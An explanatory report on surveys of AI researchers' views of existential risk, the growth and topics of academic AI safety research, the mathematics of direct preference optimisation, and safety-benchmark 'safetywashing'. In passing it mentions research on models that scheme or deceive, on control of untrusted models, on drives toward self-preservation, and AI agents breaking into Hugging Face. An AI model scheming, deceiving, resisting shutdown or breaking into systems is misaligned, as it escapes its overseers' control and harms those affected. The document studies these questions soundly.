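AI Impacts is a research group in Berkeley that studies the future of AI. Katja Grace has led all of its surveys, which have used nearly the same questions. In 2016 and 2022, her team wrote to researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML. In 2023, it added ICLR, AAAI, IJCAI and a leading journal, and invited everyone whose contact details it could find, about 20,000 people.

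| Year | Researchers who took part | Response rate | Median chance of an extremely bad outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 5% |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 5% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 5% |

For the last column, respondents were told to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They then assigned probabilities adding up to 100% to five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad", with human extinction as the example of the worst.

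Answers varied widely around the median. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report that 38% of respondents in 2023 gave the worst outcome a chance of at least 10%. Still, 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. Nearly half of these optimists gave the worst outcome at least a 5% chance, and more than half of the pessimists gave the best outcome at least 5%. Many respondents who gave the worst outcome a 5% chance were therefore expressing uncertainty more than an expectation of disaster.

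Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, ChatGPT came out and Hinton and Bengio began their public warnings. Researchers came to expect powerful AI much sooner, and the date by which they gave it a 50% chance of being feasible moved from 2060 to 2047. They did not become more pessimistic about the result, as the share who gave the worst outcome at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%, and the mean estimate fell from 14% to 9%. The wider choice of conferences in 2023 probably doesn't explain this, because NeurIPS and ICML authors gave much the same answers that year as everyone else.

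Each respondent in 2023 also got one of three more direct questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", which is close to the usual definition of existential risk.

| How likely is it that... | Median | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|
| future AI advances cause this? | 5% | 47% |
| people's inability to control advanced AI causes this? | 10% | 51% |
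| future AI advances cause this within 100 years? | 5% | 41% |

The second answer ought to be lower than the first, since losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause such a disaster. Different people answered each question, so nobody contradicted themselves. The medians also exaggerate the gap because respondents like round numbers. If 47% of them say 10% or more, the median can be 5%, but if 51% do, it is 10%. That difference of four percentage points could be chance. But the medians for these two questions were also 5% and 10% in 2022, so people may find a disaster more believable when the question mentions how it would happen.

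Grace's team ran another survey in 2024, but its results do not seem to have come out by early December 2026. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, written after the 2023 results appeared in a journal in October 2025, still described the 2024 results as "coming soon".

### Dietterich's objection

Tom Dietterich, the former AAAI president who helped organise the first reliability workshop, was invited to take the survey in 2023 but declined after reading the questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he complains that many of them come from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". For some questions, respondents had to assume that machines will outperform people at everything, which not every researcher accepts. He thinks almost any answer to such a question could support an alarming conclusion. He would rather fund careful studies of each risk and benefit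 than collect guesses that respondents don't have to justify.

Grace replied that it matters whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that at least one survey should ask them. AI Impacts adds that people had often assumed nobody working in AI was worried. If that had been true, it would have been a good reason for the public to relax, so even rough guesses are useful for showing it was false.

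Dietterich is right about the question that assumes superhuman machines, but the three direct questions did not make that assumption and got similar answers. His complaint about guesswork is harder to dismiss, because the same researchers gave very different forecasts when Grace's team changed the wording. They gave machines a 50% chance of being able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but the date was 2116 when the question was about every occupation. An occupation consists of tasks, so the two dates should be close.

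Some of their forecasts have also proved inaccurate. In 2023 they expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it could solve a long-standing problem in mathematics, but it solved a Millennium Prize problem in 2026. They could still be right about whether people will control AI even if they misjudged how fast it would improve, but that is little reason to trust their exact percentages.

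People are also bad at expressing small probabilities. Grace and colleagues cite a study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the researchers asked. The estimates were much lower when the question included examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning. AI Impacts doubts that this explains its own results, because someone who meant one in a million would be more likely to enter 0% or 1% than 5%, and many respondents entered 10% or more. This is reasonable, but the median is probably best read as "unlikely, though not negligible".

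Other surveys that Grace and colleagues summarise also show how much the results depend on the question and the sample. A 2019 survey of 524 NeurIPS and ICML authors, about 20% of those invited, used the same five-outcome scale and found a median probability of 2% for the worst outcome. In a 2022 survey of 327 researchers in computational linguistics, about 5% of the target group, 36% agreed it was plausible that AI decisions could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. A researcher who thinks such a catastrophe has a 5% chance might agree or disagree, depending on what "plausible" means to them.

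In a third study, also from 2022, participants estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median was 3% among AI specialists, 2% among specialists in nuclear and biological risks, and 0.38% among 88 "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting world events. Nobody has a record of predicting extinctions, so the superforecasters' lower estimate is not necessarily more accurate.

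### Who answered, and who didn't

About 85% of the researchers invited in 2023 did not take part. If worried researchers were more likely to respond, the results overstate how worried the field is. Grace's team tried to prevent this by describing the topic only as "the future of AI progress" and offering $50. Of those who answered any questions, 95% reached the end, so few can have quit because they objected to the extinction questions.

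Dietterich's refusal shows that a sceptic could still drop out before answering any questions. In 2024 the team gave people who declined to take part a link where they could explain why. Only twelve used it, and two said they disliked the consequences they expected from such research. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher at Hugging Face, told Scientific American that busy senior people were less likely to reply, and that the survey left out the main conferences on AI ethics. Among those who replied, seniority made little difference to their estimates of the risk. The omission of the ethics conferences probably matters more, because many of the people most critical of the focus on extinction publish there.

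AI Impacts also compared respondents by how much they had thought about the social effects of machines smarter than people. Those who had thought about them little or very little gave the same median, 5%, as everyone else, so committed safety researchers did not produce the result. But the comparison also gives Dietterich's complaint some support, because many of the estimates came from people who had barely considered the question.

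Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund paid for the survey, and critics suspect that the funders' concern about existential risk influenced it. AI Impacts answers that much of the money went to respondents in order to reduce bias. A funder's interests could more easily affect which questions a survey includes than how 2,778 people answer them.

About 1,000 people who had recently published at leading AI venues, or 38% of the survey's respondents, gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance. That is too many to dismiss as a fringe, even if none of the 85% who didn't respond share their view. But with so many not responding, the survey doesn't show that 38% of the whole field would say the same.

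### What worries researchers most

In June and July 2024, a team at University College London (UCL) invited 99,516 AI preprint authors to take a survey that let them name their own concerns. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analyses 4,260 responses, from 4.3% of those invited. The reported response rate is higher, at 7.6%, because it counts everyone who started the survey.

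One question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team sorted the 3,718 written answers by hand, placing each in up to three categories.

| Worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Jobs | 7.1% |
| Hype | 5.1% |
| Bias | 4.5% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Superintelligent or sentient AI | 2.0% |
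| Unspecified fears about safety | 1.6% |
| Disempowerment of people | 1.0% |

More researchers were worried about hype than about extinction. But the 3.4% depends on how the team defined its categories. Someone who feared losing control of AI might have been counted in any of the last five rows, which add up to 12%, or somewhat less if some answers appear in more than one. Combining other categories would raise their totals too, and malicious use and misuse together would still be well ahead.

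The answers also varied with respondents' expectations of AI. About half (51%) agreed that artificial general intelligence is inevitable. Around 5% of this group named existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who did not think it inevitable, who were much more likely to name hype.

O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers mostly see AI as "normal technology", in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense, and worry about how people will use it. They criticise AI Impacts for treating researchers as forecasters and leaving little room for other ideas of risk. AI Impacts replies that the UCL survey had a far lower response rate, reported no efforts to reduce or measure bias in who answered, and apparently discarded a fifth of the completed responses. Both criticisms are fair, because an open question is better for learning what people are thinking about, and AI Impacts did more to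 check whether its respondents were typical.

The UCL team's popular account of its survey, Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, answers the question in its title with "Our survey suggests not". This overstates the result, because asking people about their greatest worry can't show that they have no others.

### How both results can be true

Consider 100 imaginary researchers who answer both surveys.

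| Researchers | Chance they give to extinction or similar | Greatest worry |
|---|---|---|
| 37 | 1% | Hype, privacy or bias |
| 20 | 5% | Jobs |
| 40 | 10% | Misinformation or malicious use |
| 3 | 30% | Extinction |

The researchers' median estimate is 5%. Forty-three of them give at least 10%, about as many as in the AI Impacts surveys. Only three name extinction as their greatest worry, though all of them answered honestly and understood the questions.

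A researcher in the third row might be nearly certain that faked videos will distort elections within a few years, and also think there is a 10% chance of extinction at some unknown date. That researcher might naturally worry more about the videos. Ranking the dangers by expected deaths would put extinction first, since a 10% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 800 million expected deaths. Most people don't decide what to worry about this way, and some may not believe their own 10% estimate firmly enough to act on it.

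In 2023, 1,345 respondents to the AI Impacts survey that produced the 5% median also rated how much concern eleven possible developments deserved over the next thirty years. False information came first, with 86% calling for substantial or extreme concern, and 73% said the same about AI helping dangerous groups make tools such as engineered viruses. When Grace and colleagues ranked the scenarios by extreme concern, a catastrophe caused by a powerful AI system with badly set goals came seventh, behind several more familiar harms.

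### Concern without much knowledge

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field tested how much researchers knew about AI safety. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly NeurIPS authors, and 111 (10%) responded. The respondents rated their agreement with nine statements before reading a short passage about AI.

Before the reading, 77% agreed that "technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks". But 43% also agreed that people generally overstate those risks, and 42% that artificial general intelligence is too far away to be worth worrying about. The first two figures add up to 120%, so if everyone rated both statements, at least a fifth of respondents agreed with both. The two views are compatible, because people can overstate a risk that researchers should still be concerned about.

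Field recruited most of the safety researchers in the sample through a safety fellowship, which could have raised the 77%. But there were only about ten of them, so even if all ten agreed, about three quarters of the other respondents must have agreed too.

Familiarity with the field's ideas was much lower. Among academics, 30% had never heard of the alignment problem or had only heard the name. The figure was 63% for scalable oversight, the problem of supervising an AI system when people can't check all its work. It was 70% for instrumental convergence, the technical name for Russell's point that almost any goal gives a machine reason to protect itself and gather resources. By comparison, 44% knew as little about Markov random fields, a fairly specialised topic in machine learning.

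Some of this may be ignorance of jargon. A researcher could know Russell's example of the robot that won't let anyone stop it fetching coffee without knowing that it illustrates instrumental convergence. Field also found that the least concerned respondents tended to know the least about these concepts, and suggests that safety researchers should start by explaining them. But the concern could come before the knowledge, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about the subject.

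Respondents' beliefs tended to fall into two groups. Some saw future AI as a tool without goals of its own, which people could always switch off, while others expected advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves. Ordinary researchers are divided over essentially the same question as LeCun and Russell.

### What academics say to each other

The 25 interviews that Field and colleagues held in 2025 give some idea of whether researchers feel free to discuss these beliefs at work, which a survey can't easily show. The participants included nine academics, seven researchers at leading AI companies and four who had left such companies. Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes and covered whether AI could automate AI research and what would happen if it did.

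All the company researchers said they regularly discussed AI improving itself, and that their employers encouraged it. The academics were more likely to expect fundamental obstacles. One doctoral student doubted that language models could produce ideas that change a field, partly because even experts can't recognise such ideas in advance. That doubt was easier to believe before AI solved a Millennium Prize problem, although proving a theorem is not the same as choosing what to study. But a professor in the same study saw no obstacle to automating a doctoral student's work.

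The participants also described social pressure. One doctoral student said that an academic who raised an intelligence explosion risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". A company researcher thought academics feared losing funding. A professor said scepticism was part of academic culture, where someone who doesn't criticise appears not to know enough.

Academics have good reasons to be sceptical, since AI researchers have promised too much for decades. Investors reward company researchers for believing in rapid progress, and people who already believe in it are more likely to join these companies. But company researchers also see new systems first. The interviews can't show how common any of these attitudes are, but they suggest one reason why an academic might give extinction a 10% chance in an anonymous survey and never mention it in a department meeting.

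### Should AI development slow down?

In 2023 Grace's team asked researchers what rate of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. Of those who answered, 35% preferred slower progress, including only 5% who wanted it to be much slower, while 27% chose the current speed and 39% preferred faster progress. Evidently, many researchers who saw some risk of extinction did not favor slowing down.

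Opinion may have changed since then. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. This would be a large shift in three years if the two samples were comparable. But this is a second-hand news report, and the result is hard to interpret without the survey's sample, response rate and wording. Researchers could answer a question about the most capable systems differently from one about AI progress in general, and "slowing or stopping" covers both a modest delay and a complete ban.

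The AI Impacts and UCL results date from 2023 and 2024, before AI agents broke into Hugging Face and AI began solving famous mathematical problems. They are good evidence of what researchers thought when academic safety research was growing fastest, but researchers' views may have changed since.

### Support for safety research

Researchers agree much more about safety research than about extinction. Grace's team asked whether society should prioritize AI safety research more than it currently does, defining this as research aimed mainly at reducing AI's potential risks rather than improving its capabilities. The share who said yes rose from 49% in 2016 to 68% in 2022 and 70% in 2023. Respondents were judging against the level at the time, so support for more safety research grew even though the amount was already increasing.

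This definition doesn't mention extinction, and someone concerned only about unreliable medical software could answer yes. Half the respondents in 2023 saw a version that included bias among its examples, which made no difference to the results. The 70% is therefore good evidence that researchers support safety research in a broad sense, but weak evidence of how many would support work on loss of control.

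Survey respondents read a summary of Russell's argument that an advanced AI system gives people exactly what they ask for and not what they want. In 2023, 54% called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI. But respondents did not generally consider it more valuable to work on now than other problems. Of those asked about people's concerns over future AI risks, 55% said the concerns were due largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research.

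Belief in existential risk is respectable among machine-learning researchers, many of whom consider it more likely than they would accept for a plane crash. As a public priority, however, they rank it below misinformation and misuse. A majority support safety research, but mostly for reasons that don't require putting extinction first. A typical department could therefore welcome a colleague who works on making language models safer but remain unconvinced by one who describes the job as saving humanity.

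## How did the topics move to language-model alignment?

Between 2020 and 2022, adversarial robustness was the largest topic in safety research at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. Interpretability passed it in 2023. Both results come from the 2026 count of 2,328 safety papers, which sorted them into 17 topics and also found that safety's share of papers had risen 25-fold. Silva sorted 2,182 papers from ten conferences in a similar way.

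| Topic | Three main conferences, 2019–2026 | Silva, ten conferences, 2020–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 | 761 |
| Alignment training | 457 | 398 |
| Adversarial robustness | 298 | 127 |
| Red-teaming | 286 | 422 |
| Safeguards | 199 | 124 |
| Scalable oversight | 164 | 113 |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | 55 | 11 |
| Scheming and deception | 34 | 14 |
| Agent foundations | 27 | 37 |
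| AI welfare | 2 | 1 |

Alignment training includes preference training, which uses people's judgements to improve a model's answers. Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its faults before someone else does. Safeguards are the filters and refusals that block harmful requests. Agent foundations is the theory of idealised agents and includes the off-switch problem.

Nine in ten papers in the first column date from 2024 or later, so the totals mostly reflect recent research. The boundary between adversarial robustness and red-teaming differs between the two counts, but the two topics together make up 25% of the papers in each.

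The two counts differ for the early years. In Silva's data, interpretability and monitoring already accounted for 19 of the 34 safety papers in 2020. Their share fell from 56% to 33% by 2025, while the share of papers on attacking, testing or constraining models rose from 18% to 60%. The number of interpretability and monitoring papers still grew about 22-fold, to roughly 420 of 1,282. There were so few papers in the early years that the classification of a handful of borderline cases could decide which topic led. Neither count includes most research on fooling image classifiers, so both understate how much robustness research there was before language models.

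The share of papers on agent foundations fell the most in relative terms, from about six of Silva's 34 in 2020 to about eight of 1,282 in 2025. About as many people seem to have been publishing this kind of theory as before, while the field grew 38-fold.

### Why researchers changed subject

ChatGPT gave safety researchers a system with millions of users and failures that anyone could reproduce. *Concrete Problems* had used an imaginary cleaning robot to explain why people can't check everything an AI system does. In 2023, a student could ask a chatbot for a legal argument and find invented court cases in the reply.

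A keyword search found 25 preprints on learning from human feedback in 2021 and 1,777 in 2025. *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval* covers 22 conferences, where papers on preference alignment passed 200 a year by 2025, although the data for that year seem incomplete. Much of this research isn't especially about safety. Every company that sells a chatbot needs it to give answers people like, so preference training became an ordinary part of building one.

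Open-weight models mattered most for interpretability, because researchers in this field need to read and alter the numbers inside a model, which they can't do through a company's website. They could already download language models before ChatGPT, but from 2023 Meta, and later several Chinese companies, released far more capable ones.

The Allen Institute for AI, a Seattle nonprofit, goes further and publishes the training data and code for its Olmo models. This helps with research such as *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), which studies how to tell whether a model has seen a particular text in training. Outsiders can rarely check this because companies keep their data secret. The researchers trained their own variants of an Olmo model with the institute's scripts and could compare their settings, including the 2,905 training steps, with the log of the institute's own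 run.

Researchers can't learn how people use a model just by downloading it, though. Strauss and colleagues point out that only the companies have users' conversations, incident reports and internal test results. This may help explain why there was so little research on AI in everyday use. Only 6% of the universities' papers and 4% of the companies' dealt with high-stakes areas such as medicine, finance, persuasion and misinformation. Companies concentrated on aligning and testing models before release, and largely left research on bias to universities.

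New money from philanthropists and governments helped the field grow, but it probably influenced the choice of topics less than access to models did. In one tally of identifiable grants, only about $1 million went specifically to interpretability, the largest topic. Universities' ordinary budgets and general grants to research groups will have paid for more interpretability work.

### Direct preference optimisation

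Methods also became cheap enough for universities to use. The best example is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues at Stanford introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), a paper in the main track of NeurIPS that year.

Preference training had previously taken three stages. Developers first trained a language model on examples of good answers. They then had it write pairs of answers, asked people which answer in each pair was better, and trained a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices. In the last stage, the language model wrote new answers, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusted the language model to score higher. A penalty kept its answers from changing too much, because the reward model was reliable only on answers similar to those people had judged.

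The last stage took a lot of computing power and was often unstable. The usual algorithm, PPO, also needs a value model, which predicts how much reward an answer will receive. DPO trains the final model directly on the human judgements.

| What training needs | Earlier method, with PPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| People's choices between answers | Yes | Yes |
| The model in training | Yes | Yes |
| A frozen copy of the starting model | Yes | Yes |
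| A separate reward model | Yes | No |
| A value model | Yes | No |
| New answers written during training | Yes | No |

For each pair of answers, DPO reduces this loss:

loss = −log σ( β × [ log( π(a|x) / π₀(a|x) ) − log( π(b|x) / π₀(b|x) ) ] )

Here x is the prompt, a is the answer people preferred and b is the one they rejected. π is the probability that the model in training writes an answer, and π₀ is the same probability for the frozen copy. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a probability. β controls how close the model stays to its starting point.

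The log-ratio difference, in square brackets, measures how far training has shifted the model towards the better answer and away from the worse one. If it is 5, the odds of the model writing the better answer instead of the worse one are e⁵, or about 148, times what they were before training. With β at 0.1, the Stanford group's default, the formula gives σ(0.1 × 5) = σ(0.5) = 1/(1 + 0.607) = 0.62.

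If the model's probabilities are read as scores, they imply that a person would choose the better answer 62% of the time. This figure is not the probability that the model would write that answer.

| Log-ratio difference | Probability of preferring the better answer | Loss | Weight on this pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.38 | 0.97 | 0.62 |
| 0 (before training) | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.38 |
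| 20 | 0.88 | 0.13 | 0.12 |

The last column shows how much each pair affects the model. Pairs that the model ranks wrongly get the most weight, and pairs it already ranks confidently get little. When Rafailov and colleagues left out this weighting and only raised the probability of good answers and lowered that of bad ones, the model responded to some requests for a summary by repeating the word "when".

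The loss comes from rearranging the goal of the earlier method, which was to earn as much reward as possible, minus β times the drift from the starting model. Mathematicians already knew the ideal solution to that problem:

π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) × e^(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

The ideal model's probability for each answer y is the starting model's probability multiplied by a factor that grows with the reward r, then divided by Z(x) so that the probabilities add up to 1. Nobody can calculate Z(x) in practice, because it is a sum over every answer the model could write.

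Solving the equation for the reward gives

r(x,y) = β log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) + β log Z(x)

The Bradley-Terry model, a standard model of human choice, takes the probability that someone prefers answer a to answer b to be σ(r(x,a) − r(x,b)). Both answers respond to the same prompt, so they have the same Z(x), which cancels in the subtraction and leaves the expression inside the DPO loss. The language model's own probabilities can therefore replace the reward model, which explains the paper's subtitle, "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model".

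### How well DPO worked

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on film reviews, summaries of Reddit posts and replies to users' questions, using models with up to 6 billion parameters. GPT-4 compared each model's summaries with human-written ones, and chose DPO's 61% of the time and PPO's 57% of the time. When people compared the two directly, they chose DPO over PPO 58% of the time. On news articles, which neither model had seen in training, the rates against human-written summaries fell to 36% for DPO and 26% for PPO.

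These differences are modest, and a better-tuned PPO might have eliminated some of them. But even a method that only equalled PPO would have been attractive, because it took a fraction of the effort. The Stanford group also didn't need to pay for new human judgements to train on, because it reused summaries that OpenAI's researchers had collected ratings for and 170,000 conversations that Anthropic had published.

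Later projects show how accessible the method is. *WildTrace* (2026) ran DPO on an open model with 7 billion parameters using eight graphics processors, which many university groups have or can rent. *OffSeeker* (2026) used DPO to train an agent that searches for information, because letting the agent practise online would have cost much more. Its developers had the agent attempt each task several times, asked another language model to grade the attempts, and paired the two best with the two worst. This produced about 21,000 pairs without anyone judging them by hand.

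One weakness of DPO is that its loss depends only on the difference between the two answers' log-ratios, so training can reduce the loss while making the model less likely to write either answer. If the log-ratio is −2 for the better answer and −7 for the worse one, the difference is still 5 and the loss is the same as before. But the better answer is now about 14% as likely as it was, and the lost probability has gone to other answers that nobody has judged. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) describes this problem and offers a modified loss that reduces it.

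Another difficulty is that the algebra assumes the model can represent any set of probabilities, which real networks can't. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) calls the method a "landmark step" but shows that this mismatch can make the result depend on which comparisons are in the data. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an overview of the field, adds that DPO inherits any biases and gaps in its fixed set of judgements, and that it has not made the older approach obsolete.

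In practice, developers combine these methods. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes how the Allen Institute trains its models first on example answers, then on preferences, and finally with reinforcement learning. The last stage increasingly uses tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics problems. This training requires one system to generate answers and another to check them. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) notes that developers must also copy the updated model quickly and repeatedly to the machines that generate the answers. Universities can afford DPO, but some of the training that now matters most is again becoming too demanding for them to run.

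### Two university studies of language models

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025), Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark of MIT studied how three open-weight models add whole numbers below 100. They found that the models represent each number as a point on a helix. The representation includes circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers, rather like a set of dials.

A dial makes addition easy because its angles can be added. On the dial that repeats every 10 numbers, each step is 36 degrees, so 7 is at 252 degrees and 8 is at 288. These add up to 540 degrees, or one and a half turns, which points to 5, the last digit of 15. The other dials and the length of the spring give the rest of the answer.

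Finding a pattern inside a network doesn't prove that the network uses it. Kantamneni and Tegmark therefore replaced some of the models' internal activity with values calculated from the helix, and this affected the answers as their explanation predicted. They could not work out exactly how the networks combine the angles. Addition is also an unusually well-defined task with known right answers, and researchers are still far from being able to tell from a model's internal activity whether it intends to deceive someone. But two people at a university could do the study, which was possible only because the models were open.

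The evaluation study *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), by Liwei Jiang of the University of Washington and colleagues, won a best paper award at NeurIPS. It tested whether language models vary their replies to questions with many good answers. The team collected 26,000 such questions from real users and more than 31,000 human ratings of answers. When they asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, most replies compared time to a river or a weaver. Models from different companies often gave very similar answers.

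Jiang and colleagues also found that reward models and language models acting as judges matched human ratings less well when people disagreed with one another. This is a problem for preference training because the Bradley–Terry formula assumes that a single reward lies behind everyone's choices, and people who like plain prose don't share one with people who like ornate prose. Training on their pooled judgements may produce answers that few people object to but that all sound alike. The paper might not count as safety research under a narrow definition, since dull writing doesn't endanger anyone, but it tests whose preferences a model has learned, which alignment researchers need to know.

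### What carried over from robustness

Researchers who moved from image classifiers to language models kept testing for the worst result an attacker can get, because an average score can hide a serious weakness. If each harmful request has an independent 1% chance of getting past a safeguard, the safeguard blocks 99% of them on average, but someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. A real attacker can also learn from failures and share whatever works.

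They also brought their distrust of new defences, so testing a safeguard only against old attacks is now hard to justify. One group still proposes a defence and another looks for its weak points.

The mathematics carried over less well, because it relied on a strict limit to how far an attacker could change an image. A chatbot's users can type anything, so the search for attacks has no natural limit. It is also harder to decide whether an attack has succeeded. An image classifier's answer can be checked against the correct label, but someone has to judge whether a chatbot's reply would help a criminal.

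The subject improved in one respect. Gilmer and colleagues' complaint about unrealistic attackers no longer applies, because people do try to get chatbots to ignore their safeguards, and some of them mean harm.

### What conferences rarely publish

Some of the topics that most worry people who fear catastrophe hardly appear at the three main conferences. Of the 2,328 papers in the 2026 count, 34 are about scheming and deception, and nine are about control, meaning methods for using a model safely even if it can't be trusted. Five are about models that researchers deliberately trained to have a fault, and three are about biological risks. Two are about AI welfare, the question of whether AI systems have interests that people should respect.

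Deception, control, biological risks and tests for dangerous capabilities make up a small part of academic safety research. Together they account for 101 papers, or 4.3%, in one count and only 1.3% in Silva's. Much of the gap comes from capability tests, with 55 papers in the first count and 11 in Silva's. Silva's data also end before 2026.

There are several plausible reasons. The models that can scheme competently or help a biologist are mostly the strongest ones, which companies don't let outsiders download. A thorough paper on biological risks may contain information that its authors shouldn't publish. Deception is hard to define precisely enough for a reviewer, while a higher score on a familiar test is easy to understand.

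Researchers may also publish this work outside the main tracks, so the counts can't show how much of the shortage comes from a lack of research.

### Do safety scores measure safety?

A paper can be about language models, use the word "alignment" and report a higher score on a safety test without making anything safer. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) investigated how often flaws in the tests explain this. They define safetywashing as passing off general capability improvements as progress on safety. Co-author Dan Hendrycks had earlier tested image classifiers on blurred and noisy photographs. The study appeared in the datasets and benchmarks track of NeurIPS.

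They gave 26 chat models a single score for general capability, based on 12 tests of subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. The score combines the test results, weighted to best capture how the models differ, and it accounted for about 71% of the variation. They then checked whether models with higher capability scores also ranked higher on safety tests. A correlation of 100% would mean that the two rankings were identical, and −100% that one was the reverse of the other.

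| What the safety test rewards | Correlation with general capability |
|---|---|
| Answering questions about long texts (used in oversight research) | 89% |
| Recognising everyday moral judgements | 82% |
| Not repeating common misconceptions | 81% |
| Conversation that a judge likes | 79% |
| Avoiding stereotypes | 29% |
| Resisting people's attempts to bypass safeguards | −31% |
| Not echoing the user's opinions | −67% |
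| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −88% |

For comparison, scores on the mathematics sections of the SAT and the ACT, the two main American college entrance exams, have a correlation of about 82%. Around half of the safety tests were highly correlated with capability. These include the truthfulness test from Evans and his Oxford colleagues, which asks about common misconceptions. A developer could improve its scores on these tests by training a larger model, without doing any safety research.

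The choice of formula can cause the same confusion. Calibration means that a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. A model that is always 70% confident and right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that is always 95% confident and right 95% of the time. But the Brier score, a popular measure where lower is better, is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 for the first model and 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475 for the second. The second scores better only because it is more accurate. Across language models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while a measure of calibration error alone had a correlation of 20.1%.

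Scores on fixed sets of difficult examples, written to fool older models, mostly correlated with model capability, but scores on tests in which an attacker searched for failures did not, for either images or language. That is a good argument for keeping the worst-case approach from robustness research.

Ren and colleagues want researchers to report how closely any new safety test tracks capability, and to design tests that don't track it. They doubt that voluntary good practice will be enough. Early research on corrupted images used scores that adjusted for a model's general accuracy, but later papers went back to simpler scores. Companies also have an incentive to look responsible, and academics can attract grants by presenting ordinary research as safety work. A famous safety researcher's name may also be enough to get a paper accepted as safety work.

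A correlation with capability doesn't show that the property a safety test measures is unimportant. A model that stops repeating medical myths is safer for its users whatever the cause. A low correlation also doesn't show that a test is good, as Ren and colleagues acknowledge. Larger developers may also do more safety training, which would make safety and capability scores rise together even if capability contributed little. The results describe models from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones could behave differently.

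*The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* advises researchers to "focus on safety problems that aren't solved with scale". This is a sensible way to allocate scarce researchers, but the paper goes too far in concluding that alignment theory is a counterproductive guide to research. Its data show that verbal arguments are bad at predicting which tests will track capability. However, Soares and colleagues identified a possible failure in their work on the off switch before any system existed to test, and Ren and colleagues cite this sort of speculation as useful.

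The criticism applies to alignment training, the second-largest topic at the three main conferences. Rafailov and colleagues judged DPO by whether people and GPT-4 liked its summaries, and people tend to like the work of more capable models. DPO can train a model to refuse dangerous requests or to write better advertising, so some of the 457 papers on alignment training are probably as much about making better products as about preventing harm.

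Later studies have addressed the problem but not solved it. Silva cites Ren and colleagues to justify classifying general reliability gains separately from safety. The team behind the 2026 count considered scoring each paper by how much it might reduce existential risk, but found that language models judged this poorly and that people sometimes disagreed with one another. They concluded that the field should now focus more on the quality and relevance of its research than on producing more papers.

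## When did departments begin to hire and teach in AI safety?

Between 2019 and 2021, Berkeley, MIT and Cambridge each hired a young faculty member with a declared interest in AI safety. All three started before ChatGPT was released and well before the jump in conference papers. Many of the other academics who now lead safety groups were already professors working on other subjects before they took up safety.

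### The first hires

Jacob Steinhardt, a co-author of *Concrete Problems*, joined Berkeley's statistics department in autumn 2019, after a doctorate at Stanford and time working at Open Philanthropy and OpenAI. Shortly before he started, he said in *Jacob Steinhardt* that his main interest was algorithms that are "reliable and easy for humans to reason about". One of his projects was to build systems provably secure against every attack of a defined kind. Statisticians have long studied how to draw conclusions from corrupted data, so the department could have hired him without taking a view on advanced AI.

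Steinhardt gives broader reasons of his own in the Future of Life Institute's *Jacob Noah Steinhardt*. He writes that AI may automate and then surpass almost all human labour in the coming decades. He wants better forecasts, better tools for alignment, and a community of people ready to act on them.

MIT made a clearer safety hire in July 2021, when Dylan Hadfield-Menell started as an assistant professor. He had written *The Off-Switch Game* as a doctoral student at Berkeley. MIT's announcement, *Dylan Hadfield-Menell*, describes his research as focused on "the value alignment problem" and mentions robotics only afterwards. He also received a named chair for junior faculty, effective the same month, according to MIT's *Five in EECS Appointed to Career Development Professorships*. Open Philanthropy had hoped that Berkeley's centre would make it easier to build a career in safety, and Hadfield-Menell,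 who had worked on alignment as a student there, got a job at one of the world's leading departments.

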